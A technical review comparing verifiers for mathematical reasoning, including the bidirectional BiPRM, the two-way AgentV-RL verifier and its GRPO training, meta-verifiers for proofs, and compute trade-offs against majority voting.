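Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, describe BiPRM, a model that scores every step twice without writing a review. It reads the steps once in their original order and once from last to first, keeping the words within each step in their normal order. The researchers learn how much weight to give each reading and test whether the direction matters.

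For a problem q and a solution with steps s₁ to s_T, the two scores for step t are

Lₜ = F(sₜ | q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

Rₜ = F(sₜ | q, s_T, …, sₜ₊₁)

where F is the scoring model. In the reverse reading, F scores the last step first, with only the problem for comparison. This is the closest BiPRM comes to a backward check, because it doesn't substitute the answer into the problem or run any code.

The weight for each step comes from a small added network, called a gate:

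wₜ = σ(MLP[hₜᴸ; hₜᴿ])

Here hₜᴸ and hₜᴿ are the scoring model's internal states at step t in the two readings, MLP is the small network, and σ keeps the weight between 0 and 1. The final score for the step is wₜLₜ + (1 − wₜ)Rₜ, and the score for the whole solution is its lowest step score, since one bad step can invalidate the rest.

*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the similarly named BiRM, which reads only forward. It is "bi-directional" in that it adds the correctness of the steps so far to the estimated chance of reaching the right answer.

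Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained BiPRM on 397,927 solutions from Math-Shepherd, a dataset with automatic step labels. To label each step, a model continues the solution from that step several times, and the label records whether it reaches the right answer. These labels can be wrong. In one published case, a circle's area divided by its circumference is 20, and the step πr²/(2πr) = 20 is correct but labeled "false". BiPRM gives that step a score of 1.00.

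On average, the forward reading is more accurate near the end of a solution, when it has covered most of the steps, and the reverse reading is more accurate near the beginning. The gate accordingly gives the forward reading more weight as the solution goes on.

### What the second reading catches

In the paper's main example, a sequence starts with a₁ = 1 and each later term is twice the previous one plus 1. The solver correctly calculates the next terms as 3, 7 and 15 but then guesses the formula aₙ = 2n − 1. This formula works for the first two terms but gives 5 instead of 7 for the third. The correct formula is aₙ = 2ⁿ − 1. The solver then claims to prove its guess by induction, which means checking the first case and showing that each case implies the next.

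| Step | Forward only | Reverse only | BiPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Calculates 3, 7 and 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2. Guesses 2n − 1 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 3. Checks the first case | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 4. Claims each case implies the next | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 5. Concludes that the formula holds | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The forward model's lowest score is 0.99, and BiPRM's is 0.01. A plain average of the forward and backward scores would give step 4 a score of 0.50, so the outcome depends on the gate giving the forward score very little weight.

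The forward model had enough information to reject steps 2 and 4, although Zhang, Gao and colleagues attribute its failure to not seeing the later steps. By step 2, its input already included the third term, 7, which contradicts the formula. In step 4, the solver claims that 2aₖ + 1 equals 2(k + 1) − 1, but substituting aₖ = 2k − 1 into 2aₖ + 1 gives 4k − 1.

The circle problem shows the opposite failure. After writing πr²/(2πr) = 20, the solver drops the 2 and gets r²/r = 20, so it answers 20 instead of 40. The reverse model scores the faulty step 0.63, the forward model scores it 0.01, and BiPRM scores it 0.18. The reverse model misses the error because it hasn't yet processed the previous line, which contains the 2. All three models score the final step at 0.01 or lower, so any of them would have rejected the solution.

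### Results in selection and error-finding

Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested BiPRM with all 54 combinations of three scoring models, three training objectives, three solvers and two sets of mathematics problems. For each combination, they averaged best-of-N accuracy over five values of N from 8 to 128. BiPRM had a higher average than the forward-only model in every combination.

| Scoring model | Forward only | BiPRM |
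|---|---|---|
| Rho-Math-1B | 36.15% | 40.37% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.38% | 51.30% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 47.00% | 50.29% |

The paper's headline gain of 10.6% is relative to the forward-only accuracy, and the difference is about four percentage points.

Part of BiPRM's gain comes from losing less accuracy as the number of candidates grows. In one setup with Rho-Math-1B, the forward-only model's accuracy falls from 43.6% with 8 candidates to 29.5% with 128, while BiPRM's falls from 47.5% to 44.6%. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar decline with their verifier in 2021, though only beyond about 400 candidates.

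The rule for combining step scores mattered little. Across all the combinations, accuracy averaged 47.5% with the mean of the step scores, 47.3% with the minimum, 47.0% with the product and 45.9% with the maximum. The maximum did surprisingly well for a rule that judges a solution by its best step.

For error-finding, Zhang, Gao and colleagues used ProcessBench and tested only the Qwen model. These are the F1 scores when they trained it to classify steps as correct or incorrect:

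| Problem set | Forward only | BiPRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.8 | 46.8 |
| MATH | 37.7 | 37.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 13.3 | 32.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.0 | 28.0 |

With all three training objectives, the average rises from 24.6 to 30.2. The paper reports an average relative gain of 37.7%, but this depends heavily on OlympiadBench, where the forward-only scores are very low. Without that set, the gain is about 18%. BiPRM's scores are low compared with GenPRM's 80.5, though GenPRM used a larger model.

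### Direction or extra computation?

BiPRM reads every solution twice, so beating a model that reads it once doesn't show that the second direction helps. To test whether it does, Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained pairs of models that read in the same direction, using different random seeds, and averaged their scores. They compared these pairs with BiPRM in 12 settings, using the Qwen model, two training objectives, three solvers and both problem sets. The table gives the mean accuracy over the 12 settings, calculated from the paper's results.

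| Verifier | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| One forward model | 46.9% |
| One reverse model | 46.3% |
| Two forward models, averaged | 47.7% |
| Two reverse models, averaged | 47.7% |
| Both directions, averaged | 49.8% |
| BiPRM (both directions, with the gate) | 50.9% |

A second forward model adds about one point to the first. Using a reverse model instead adds about two more, and the gate adds another point. The reverse model is slightly worse than the forward model on its own, so it seems to help because it makes different mistakes.

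BiPRM beats the better of the two same-direction pairs by 0.4 to 4.8 points across settings, with a mean of 2.3. But the pairs have no gate, so it is fairer to compare them with the plain average of both directions. That average beats the better pair in 11 of the 12 settings and loses by 2.0 points in the other, for a mean lead of 1.2. This is a demanding test because the better pair is chosen separately in each setting.

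Random variation between training runs may be as large as these differences. In three settings, two forward models did worse than one, by as much as 3.1 points. Adding a second model trained the same way should help slightly or make no difference, so changing the random seed can apparently move the result by a few points. The results favour using both directions, but measuring the benefit reliably would require repeated training runs.

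BiPRM's second reading nearly doubles the computation but adds only 5% to the time for a single solution, because the graphics processor runs both readings at once. The second reading would probably add much more time on a processor that is already fully occupied.

AgentV-RL has no equivalent control. Zhang, Fu and colleagues compared the full verifier with its forward agent alone and its backward agent alone, for choosing among candidates and for revision. Each agent was competitive on its own, and the two together did best. But the full verifier writes 8,349 tokens per candidate on average and takes 323 seconds, about double what either agent uses alone.

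The same paper shows that extra reviews help by themselves. When the verifier writes k reviews of each candidate and averages their confidence scores, it chooses among candidates more accurately as k increases. The full verifier uses this average with k = 2, from one forward review and one backward review. The paper does not compare this pair with two forward reviews or two backward reviews, which would use about the same number of tokens, so the gain from adding the second agent could come from its direction, the extra review, or both.

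## Training a verifier to do both checks

AgentV-RL uses one model, Qwen3-4B, as both the forward and the backward agent, with a different set of prompts for each. The model can follow either set without extra training, but Zhang, Fu and colleagues train it in two stages to improve its verdicts. It first learns to imitate examples of successful reviews, then writes its own reviews and receives a reward for each correct verdict.

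### Making the examples

The training questions come from three public collections of mathematics problems with known answers. A solver, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes eight solutions to each question, and each solution is labeled True if its final answer is right and False if not. Zhang, Fu and colleagues then drop every question whose eight solutions are all right or all wrong.

They drop these questions to make the data more diverse, but doing so also removes a shortcut. If the solver always succeeded on easy questions and always failed on hard ones, the verifier could predict the label from the question alone. When a question has five right solutions and three wrong ones, the verifier has to read the solutions to tell them apart.

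Next, a language model reviews the solutions as the forward or backward agent. Each review produces a trace containing the plan, the checks, any code with its output, and the verdict. Zhang, Fu and colleagues keep a trace only if its verdict matches the label.

The same solver also generated the candidate solutions for the main mathematics tests, so the verifier was trained on the kinds of mistakes it would later need to find. This may give it an advantage over verifiers trained on other models' solutions. According to the published descriptions of the three collections, the test problems shouldn't be in the training data.

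### Imitating successful traces

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict each part of a trace from everything before it. It goes through 15,000 examples once. The quantity to minimise is

L = −E[ Σᵢ 1[τᵢ ≠ oᵢ] · log π(τᵢ | H₍<ᵢ₎) ]

Here H is the trace, τᵢ is its i-th part, and oᵢ is a tool output. The bracket is 1 for the verifier's own reasoning and code and 0 for tool outputs, which are masked so that the model isn't trained to predict them.

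Suppose a trace contains code to calculate C(34,3), followed by the output 5984. Without masking, the model would learn to write 5984 itself, and might later make up outputs instead of waiting for Python to run the code. With masking, it still reads the number and learns what to write next, such as an objection to the candidate's incorrect value of 5884.

### Reinforcement learning in groups of eight

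In the second stage, the verifier writes its own traces for another 50,000 examples. A trace earns +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. (TIR-Judge's reward also depends on the verdict, but takes the format and the code into account as well.)

The training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each problem and candidate, the verifier writes a group of eight traces, and GRPO compares each trace's reward with the group's average:

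Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The result, Âᵢ, is the trace's advantage. Suppose six verdicts are right and two are wrong. The mean reward is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5 and the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87. Each trace with a right verdict has an advantage of 0.5/0.87 = +0.58, and each of the others has −1.5/0.87 = −1.73. Training makes the six traces with right verdicts more probable and the other two less probable.

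| Right verdicts out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The rarer result in a group has the larger effect per trace, so a single right verdict on a hard case counts for much more than each of seven right verdicts on an easy case. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.

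If all eight rewards are the same, each one equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. With nothing to compare, Zhang, Fu and colleagues drop the group to save space in the training batch. This does little harm when all eight verdicts are right, but when all eight are wrong, training does nothing to correct a mistake the verifier makes every time. For example, a verifier that always misses the word "distinct" in a certain kind of problem would keep missing it.

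The full objective, which training tries to maximise, is

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|Hᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜÂᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)Âᵢ) − β·KL ]

where G is the group size, |Hᵢ| is the length of trace i, and ρᵢₜ is the probability of token t under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1. The KL term penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference version of itself. As in fine-tuning, tool outputs don't count.

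Every token in a trace has the same advantage, even if its line is false. In the ten-root example, the forward agent made an algebra mistake and called the result valid, but its verdict was correct. In training, a trace like that would receive the full +1, which would make the false line more probable along with the rest.

The reward also doesn't depend on the direction of the check. The backward agent in the polynomial example mostly worked forward, and this wouldn't have lowered its reward. Neither agent gets a higher reward for catching an error that the other misses, although that is the main reason for having two.

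### What each stage adds

Zhang, Fu and colleagues compared the base model with three versions of their verifier: one with the prompts but no training, one with fine-tuning only, and one with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning improved on the untrained version, and adding reinforcement learning improved the results further. They plot these results and give only one number in the text: the untrained version beat the base model by up to 2.6 points on Gaokao2023.

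The fully trained verifier's largest gain on the same problems is 5.5 points, so the prompts alone could account for almost half of it.

Another table in the paper conflicts with this comparison. It reports how untrained verifiers of different sizes perform, but its figures for the 4-billion-parameter model are identical to the fully trained verifier's in all six settings. Those figures would put the untrained verifier 5.5 points ahead of the base model, while the comparison puts it at most 2.6 points ahead. Most likely, the trained model's results ended up in the wrong table. If so, the table overstates how much an untrained verifier gains from being larger.

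The choice of base model matters more than the training. Zhang, Fu and colleagues also trained a verifier from Llama 3 8B. It chose a right answer from 128 candidates per problem for 60.6% of MATH500 problems, compared with 45.2% for their Llama 3.1 8B baseline. That gain is larger than Qwen's, but the score is still well below the 72.4% that Qwen3-4B achieves without verifier training.

### What the labels reward

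AgentV-RL prompts the verifier to judge whether a candidate's solving process is correct, but the training labels record only whether the final answer is right. The table shows the rewards for four possible reviews of the counting problem. In the last two rows, the solver has made two mistakes that cancel out.

| Candidate's total | What the review finds | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53,822 (wrong) | C(34,3) should be 5,984 | False | +1 |
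| 53,822 (wrong) | An invented error in C(33,3) | False | +1 |
| 53,922 (right) | C(34,3) should be 5,984 | False | −1 |
| 53,922 (right) | No errors | True | +1 |

The third review is the only one penalized, although its objection is correct. If six traces miss the error and two find it, each of the six gets an advantage of +0.58 and each of the two gets −1.73, so training teaches the verifier to ignore the error. The filter on the fine-tuning data has the same effect, because it discards the traces that found the error and keeps those that missed it.

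The labels suit a backward check better than a forward check, because the forward check is the one that should reject a lucky solution, yet the reward penalises the forward agent for doing so. The harm depends on how many of the solver's right answers are lucky. Lucky answers are probably more common in the training data than among solutions in general, because the data excludes questions that the solver always gets right.

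The second row shows a separate problem. There are only two possible verdicts, so a trace with a guessed verdict has about an even chance of being kept, whatever its reasoning. A solver given the invented objection to C(33,3) would try to fix a correct line.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards, distinguishes mistakes by the judge from mistakes in what the judge is asked to measure, and notes that a better judge fixes only the first kind. Answer-only labels are a mistake of the second kind, because even a program that compared final answers perfectly would label a solution True if it reached the right answer by luck.

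*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) tested a filter much like AgentV-RL's. One version kept a review only if its judgments of the individual steps matched the existing step labels, which left 65,000 reviews. The other checked only the final verdict and kept 128,000. A small model trained on the larger set was a substantially worse verifier, despite having nearly twice as much data. The test was beam search, where the verifier chooses which unfinished solutions to continue, so it probably favoured the model trained on the step-checked reviews. *SAFE* reports a similar result for questions that combine facts from several passages. Adding 5,300 examples that its checks had flagged as unverifiable made the verifier less accurate, apparently because it learned to approve steps without evidence.

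Rewarding only the verdict can still improve the reasoning. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes its reasoning, labels every step, and then judges the whole solution. Only the final judgment affects the reward, but the step labels improve too. This makes sense if checking the steps carefully is the most reliable way to reach the right verdict. It is less likely to help with lucky solutions, where careful checking leads to a verdict that doesn't match the solution's label.

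### Checking the verifier's criticisms

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for proofs, where there is often no final answer to compare. Mathematicians scored proofs written by a model, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier reads a proof without a reference solution, describes any faults it finds, and predicts the score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

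R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

These labels depend on the reasoning, so a proof no longer passes just because it reaches the right result. But the verifier can still get the full reward for scoring a bad proof 0 when the fault it cites is invented.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts score the verifier's reviews according to whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They used these scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which judges reviews. The verifier's reward then became

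R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_format is 1 if the review follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's score for the review. A verifier that gives a worthless proof the correct score of 0 but supports it with an invented fault now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores were as accurate as before. Only the score matters when choosing among candidates, so the change wouldn't help much there. It should help with revision, because the solver would spend less time on faults that don't exist. However, the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so some of the gain could come from the verifier learning to write reviews that the meta-verifier rates highly. A fresh set of expert scores would be better evidence.

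Shao and colleagues later used the two kinds of judgment to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier reviews each proof several times.
2. For every review that reports a fault, the model judges several times whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the reviews with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score.
4. If no review finds a genuine fault, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are thrown away.

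This labelling method works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. It replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgments, though they give no figure for the agreement. The weak point is the fourth step, because if every review misses the same flaw, the proof gets a perfect score and the verifier trains on its own mistake. The verifier also supplied the reward for training a solver, so the mistake could spread to the solver's proofs.

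*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the same idea to images. When the verifier rejects an image, a separate model scores the verifier's explanation, and that score becomes part of the reward.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward directly on university-level proofs. Experts had marked about 2,000 proofs for training, separating fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. They read each proof to the end because the first error was often trivial and the real flaw came later. Another model set the reward by comparing the verifier's review with the experts' notes. Kong and colleagues found that this model's judgments agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

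The table gives percentages for 94 proofs that the verifier hadn't trained on. Each row adds one change to the row above, except the third, which replaces the second row's reward. Balanced F1 combines the other two columns.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
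| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| More expert-marked proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| More valid proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Eight reviews, all of which must accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

The verdict-only reward, which used experts' verdicts on whole proofs instead of final answers, raised the verifier's rejection rate for invalid proofs by 15.7 percentage points. Rewarding the reasons as well raised it by another 4.8 points, which is fewer than five proofs in a test this small.

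The largest gain in balanced F1 came from correcting an imbalance in the data. The experts had marked the hardest cases, which were mostly invalid, so the verifier had learned to reject too many proofs. Kong and colleagues had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions and added about 1,200 of the resulting valid proofs to the data. The share of valid proofs the verifier accepted rose by almost 25 percentage points.

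Expert notes are expensive, but a proof checker can supply step labels for some problems. *LeanPRM* uses such labels in its reward. For a flawed proof, the step reward is R_c × R_i, where R_c is the fraction of correct steps that the verifier marks as correct and R_i is the fraction of incorrect steps that it marks as incorrect. If steps 5 and 6 are wrong and the verifier flags only step 6, the step reward is 1 × ½ = 0.5. The verdict is right, which brings the total reward to 0.65. AgentV-RL would give the same review its full reward. Flagging every step or no steps earns a step reward of zero, so the verifier can't do well by being uniformly strict or lenient.

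Two studies of models that judge which of two responses people would prefer found that training on verdicts alone can worsen the reasons they give. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the reasons given by human experts also appeared in the model's judgment. The share was 25% before training and fell to 21% after training on verdicts alone. Multiplying the verdict reward by a score for the reasons raised it to 37%. Verdict-only training also increased the share of the model's reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other, from 18% to 62%.

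*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct verdict came with the wrong reasons. For a 14-billion-parameter model on one set of preferences, this share rose from 40.0% to 46.9% when training rewarded only the verdict, and fell to 29.2% when the reward also required the right reasons. Across two models and three test sets, verdict-only training raised the share in five of six cases, sometimes only slightly. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and also judged whether the models' reasons matched them, so "wrong" here partly means different from Gemini's.

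Preferences are more open to interpretation than proofs, so these figures may not carry over to mathematics. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' tests, rewarding the reasons raised their larger model's average accuracy from 80.3% to 84.6%, but its accuracy in mathematics didn't improve on either test set. Their smaller model's accuracy in mathematics improved on both.

When the model was rewarded only for its reasons, it gave verdicts that contradicted them, because the reward did not depend on whether the two agreed.

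## Choosing among candidates: comparison with outcome and process reward models

Zhang, Fu and colleagues tested how well AgentV-RL chooses among candidate solutions on four sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K, MATH500, Gaokao2023 and AIME24, a set of 30 hard problems from an American high-school competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 128 solutions to each problem, and every verifier scored the same 128.

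The experiment compared AgentV-RL with five outcome reward models, five process reward models and five language models prompted to act as judges. For some of these verifiers, the table shows the percentage of problems on which each chose a correct answer from the 128 candidates.

| Verifier | Type | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao2023 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | Outcome | 53.8 | 87.6 | 39.7 | 36.7 |
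| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Outcome | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Process | 31.0 | 57.5 | 25.7 | 23.3 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Process | 66.6 | 89.6 | 39.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (the solver) | Judge | 51.0 | 83.9 | 41.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Judge | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| AgentV-RL, Llama 3 8B | Two-way | 60.6 | 90.7 | 47.0 | 40.0 |
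| AgentV-RL, Qwen3-4B | Two-way | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |

The Qwen3-4B version of AgentV-RL scored highest on three of the four sets. On GSM8K, it scored lower than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which reads each solution once and generates no text.

### The 25.2-point lead

Zhang, Fu and colleagues write in their abstract that AgentV-RL "surpasses state-of-the-art ORMs by 25.2%". This is the gap in percentage points between AgentV-RL's 79.0 and Skywork-V2-Llama-8B's 53.8 on MATH500 with 128 candidates; the relative improvement is 47%. It is the largest gap available, because outcome models did worst by comparison on MATH500. They call Skywork the previous best outcome model, but INF-ORM scored higher on MATH500 with 32, 64 and 128 candidates.

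Here are AgentV-RL's leads over stronger rivals, in percentage points, again with 128 candidates:

| Rival | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao2023 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome model (INF-ORM) | 23.6 | 1.8 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| Best process model (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 8.8 | −2.1 | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-4B as a plain judge | 6.6 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 16.7 |

The 8.8-point lead on MATH500 is 44 problems out of 500, which is unlikely to be chance. The leads over the same process model on Gaokao2023 (12 problems out of 385) and AIME24 (2 out of 30) are not strong evidence.

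The most informative comparison is with Qwen3-4B used as a judge without verifier training, because AgentV-RL starts from the same model. This plain judge already beats every outcome and process reward model on MATH500, so most of the 25.2 points come from replacing a preference model with a reasoning model. The remaining 6.6 points are the combined effect of everything AgentV-RL adds, including its training, its forward and backward checking, and its use of Python.

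The judges' prompt may also have weakened them, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. Its instructions are to keep the review concise, do substitutions mentally, and not write a new full solution. They also include using the "Expected Answer" to find mistakes, although the published template doesn't supply one.

Some of the other baselines did worse than a random choice. Figures from the revision test imply that the solver's first attempts were correct on about 47% of MATH500 problems and 81% of GSM8K problems. (The MATH500 figure is implied by the results for five of the six verifiers in that test.) The two EurusPRM models chose a correct answer on only 34% and 31% of MATH500 problems, and on 63% and 58% of GSM8K problems.

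Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, got much better results from the same two models. They used each model to choose among eight solutions from the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and reached 93.5% and 93.9% on GSM8K, just below the 94.4% that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gets with a single attempt. They ranked solutions by the lowest step score for one model and by the sum of step scores for the other. Zhang, Fu and colleagues don't specify how they combined step scores, and the wrong rule could explain results worse than chance.

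### More candidates and larger verifiers

AgentV-RL's accuracy on MATH500 rises by 5.2 points as the number of candidates increases from 32 to 128. Zhang, Fu and colleagues present this steady improvement as a strength. It distinguishes AgentV-RL from the outcome models, whose scores barely change, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B improves by almost as much on MATH500, from 65.2% to 70.2%, and by slightly more on Gaokao2023 (3.4 points against AgentV-RL's 2.9). On GSM8K, AgentV-RL's score stays at about 93% throughout.

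They also varied the size of the verifier. These are the results on MATH500 and Gaokao2023:

| Verifier size | MATH500, 32 candidates | 64 | 128 | Gaokao2023, 32 candidates | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 59.8 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 43.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 64.8 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 46.5 | 49.4 | 48.3 |
| 4 billion | 73.8 | 76.2 | 79.0 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 57.4 |

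The last row of this table of supposedly untrained verifiers repeats the trained model's figures, so the only safe comparison is between the verifiers with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Moving to the larger one adds about four to six points on MATH500.

If the first row really comes from an untrained 0.6-billion-parameter model, then a very small model that works through a solution in writing beats one of the outcome models, a 70-billion-parameter preference model, by 6.8 points on MATH500.

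### Missing baselines

The most obvious omission is a majority vote. The solver had already generated 128 solutions, so counting their answers would have taken almost no extra computation. A vote can also be much more accurate than a single attempt. For example, if 40% of the candidates reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, the right answer gets the most votes.

The comparison also lacks a single-score verifier trained on solutions labelled right or wrong, because all five outcome models learned from preferences. AgentV-RL's True and False labels would have made one easy to train. Training Qwen3-4B to predict those labels directly would show how much of the gain comes from the labelled examples and how much from the written two-way check.

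A third useful baseline would be Qwen3-4B's own answers. The model is newer than the solver and was built for long reasoning, so it might itself solve more than 79% of MATH500. If it did, having it choose among a weaker model's solutions would have little practical use, though the experiment would still be a fair test of how well it judges solutions.

Other studies have measured majority voting with the same solver. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) used 150 problems from each of MATH-500 and GSM8K. The next table shows its results, in percent, beside those of Xie and colleagues and AgentV-RL.

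| Study | Method | Candidates | MATH | GSM8K | Gaokao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Fu and colleagues | First attempt (implied) | 1 | 47.0 | 80.6 | 37.1 |
| Zhang, Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 128 | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 |
| Zhang, Fu and colleagues | AgentV-RL | 128 | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 |
| Mirzaei | One attempt | 1 | 67.9 | 90.1 | – |
| Mirzaei | Majority vote | 16 | 74.4 | 93.4 | – |
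| Xie and colleagues | Majority vote | 8 | 78.6 | 92.9 | 70.1 |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 8 | 79.8 | 94.5 | 71.4 |

In one study, a vote among eight solutions does about as well on MATH as AgentV-RL does with 128 in another study. This doesn't prove that a vote would have matched AgentV-RL on the same candidates, because AgentV-RL's candidates look unusually weak. The solver's first attempts on MATH500 were right 47% of the time, compared with 68% in Mirzaei's test. The same process model also scored almost 10 points lower when choosing among 128 of these candidates than when choosing among eight of Xie and colleagues'.

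One likely cause is the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's outputs are. Zhang, Fu and colleagues set it to 1.0 and Mirzaei to 0.7, and higher temperatures usually produce more mistakes. How each study matches answers could also matter. The process model's results agree across the two studies on GSM8K, where answers are whole numbers, and differ most on the sets where an answer can be a formula with several equivalent forms. If the grading in the AgentV-RL experiment rejected some correct formulas, every verifier would score too low on those sets.

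A verifier has more room to improve on a set of weak candidates, whatever made them weak. The 79.0% is evidence that AgentV-RL chooses well from this set, but it doesn't show that someone using the same solver at ordinary settings would gain much over a vote.

### What each check costs

Checking 128 candidates takes about 1.07 million tokens with AgentV-RL, at 8,349 per candidate, and about 0.33 million with the plain judge, at 2,560 per candidate.

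With the same number of tokens as AgentV-RL, the plain judge could review each candidate three times and average the scores. Averaging more reviews improved AgentV-RL's choices, so it might well improve the judge's. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that some of the 6.6-point lead on MATH500 comes from writing more.

There is some evidence that a structured search for errors uses tokens better than repeated judging. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compared up to 64 plain judgments per solution with a method that proposes specific errors and then votes on whether each one is real. When the number of good solutions each method could reject was limited, the structured method caught at least as many bad ones at every token budget shown. The method doesn't check in two directions, so this result supports structured checking in general, not specifically two-directional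 checking.

Process reward models use much less compute because they read the solution without writing a review. This rough comparison assumes that a solution is 500 tokens long and that compute per token is proportional to the model's size. The unit in this table is the compute needed to write one solution.

| | Work per candidate | Total for 128 candidates, including writing them |
|---|---|---|
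| Majority vote | 0 | 128 |
| 7B process model | 1 | 256 |
| Qwen3-4B as a plain judge | 2.9 | about 500 |
| AgentV-RL | 9.5 | about 1,350 |

On these assumptions, one run of AgentV-RL uses as much compute as a vote among 1,350 solutions, or about five runs of the process model that beat it on GSM8K. Longer solutions would lower its relative compute use, while rereading the problem and earlier turns would raise it.

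### More solutions or more checking

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between writing solutions and checking them. They compared majority votes with a generative verifier that averages several reviews of each candidate. The same model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, served as both solver and verifier. With S solutions and V reviews of each, the cost is

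C(S, V) = S(1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a review divided by the length of a solution. With λ = 2, for example, writing eight solutions and reviewing each one four times costs 8 × 9 = 72 units, the price of a vote among 72 solutions.

| Model | Problems | Computation needed to match voting | Largest reported gain over voting | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
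| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | 16× | Almost double | 256× |

The second row uses AgentV-RL's solver. On a small budget, voting does better than checking in every row. Checking becomes worthwhile only once extra votes stop helping, which happened at about 128 solutions for Llama 3.1 8B. Checking also helped more on hard problems, where the right answer is more often in the minority.

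Singhi and colleagues found that even with a large compute budget, it is best to increase the number of solutions faster than the number of reviews per solution. In their fitted rule, the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of reviews per solution as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. With 16 times the compute, that means about five times as many solutions and three times as many reviews of each.

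These results may not carry over to AgentV-RL, whose verifier comes from a newer and probably stronger model than its solver. Verifier quality matters, since the fine-tuned verifiers needed up to 16 times less computation than the untuned ones to reach the same accuracy. The study's verifiers also wrote short reviews without tools. But the study shows why comparing verifiers at the same number of candidates can be misleading. Llama's verifier needed only a quarter as many solutions as a vote to match its accuracy, but this looks efficient only when the computation used for the reviews is left out.

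Mirzaei tested a way of checking that takes less compute. The model wrote eight solutions and then picked the best one in a single prompt, while a program separately picked the most common answer among the same eight. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the program did better by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two problem sets. With Qwen2.5-7B, it did better by only 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be chance. In the AgentV-RL experiment, the solver also gained little from judging its own work. When it chose among its own 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem, it was right 51% of the time, four points more than its first attempts.

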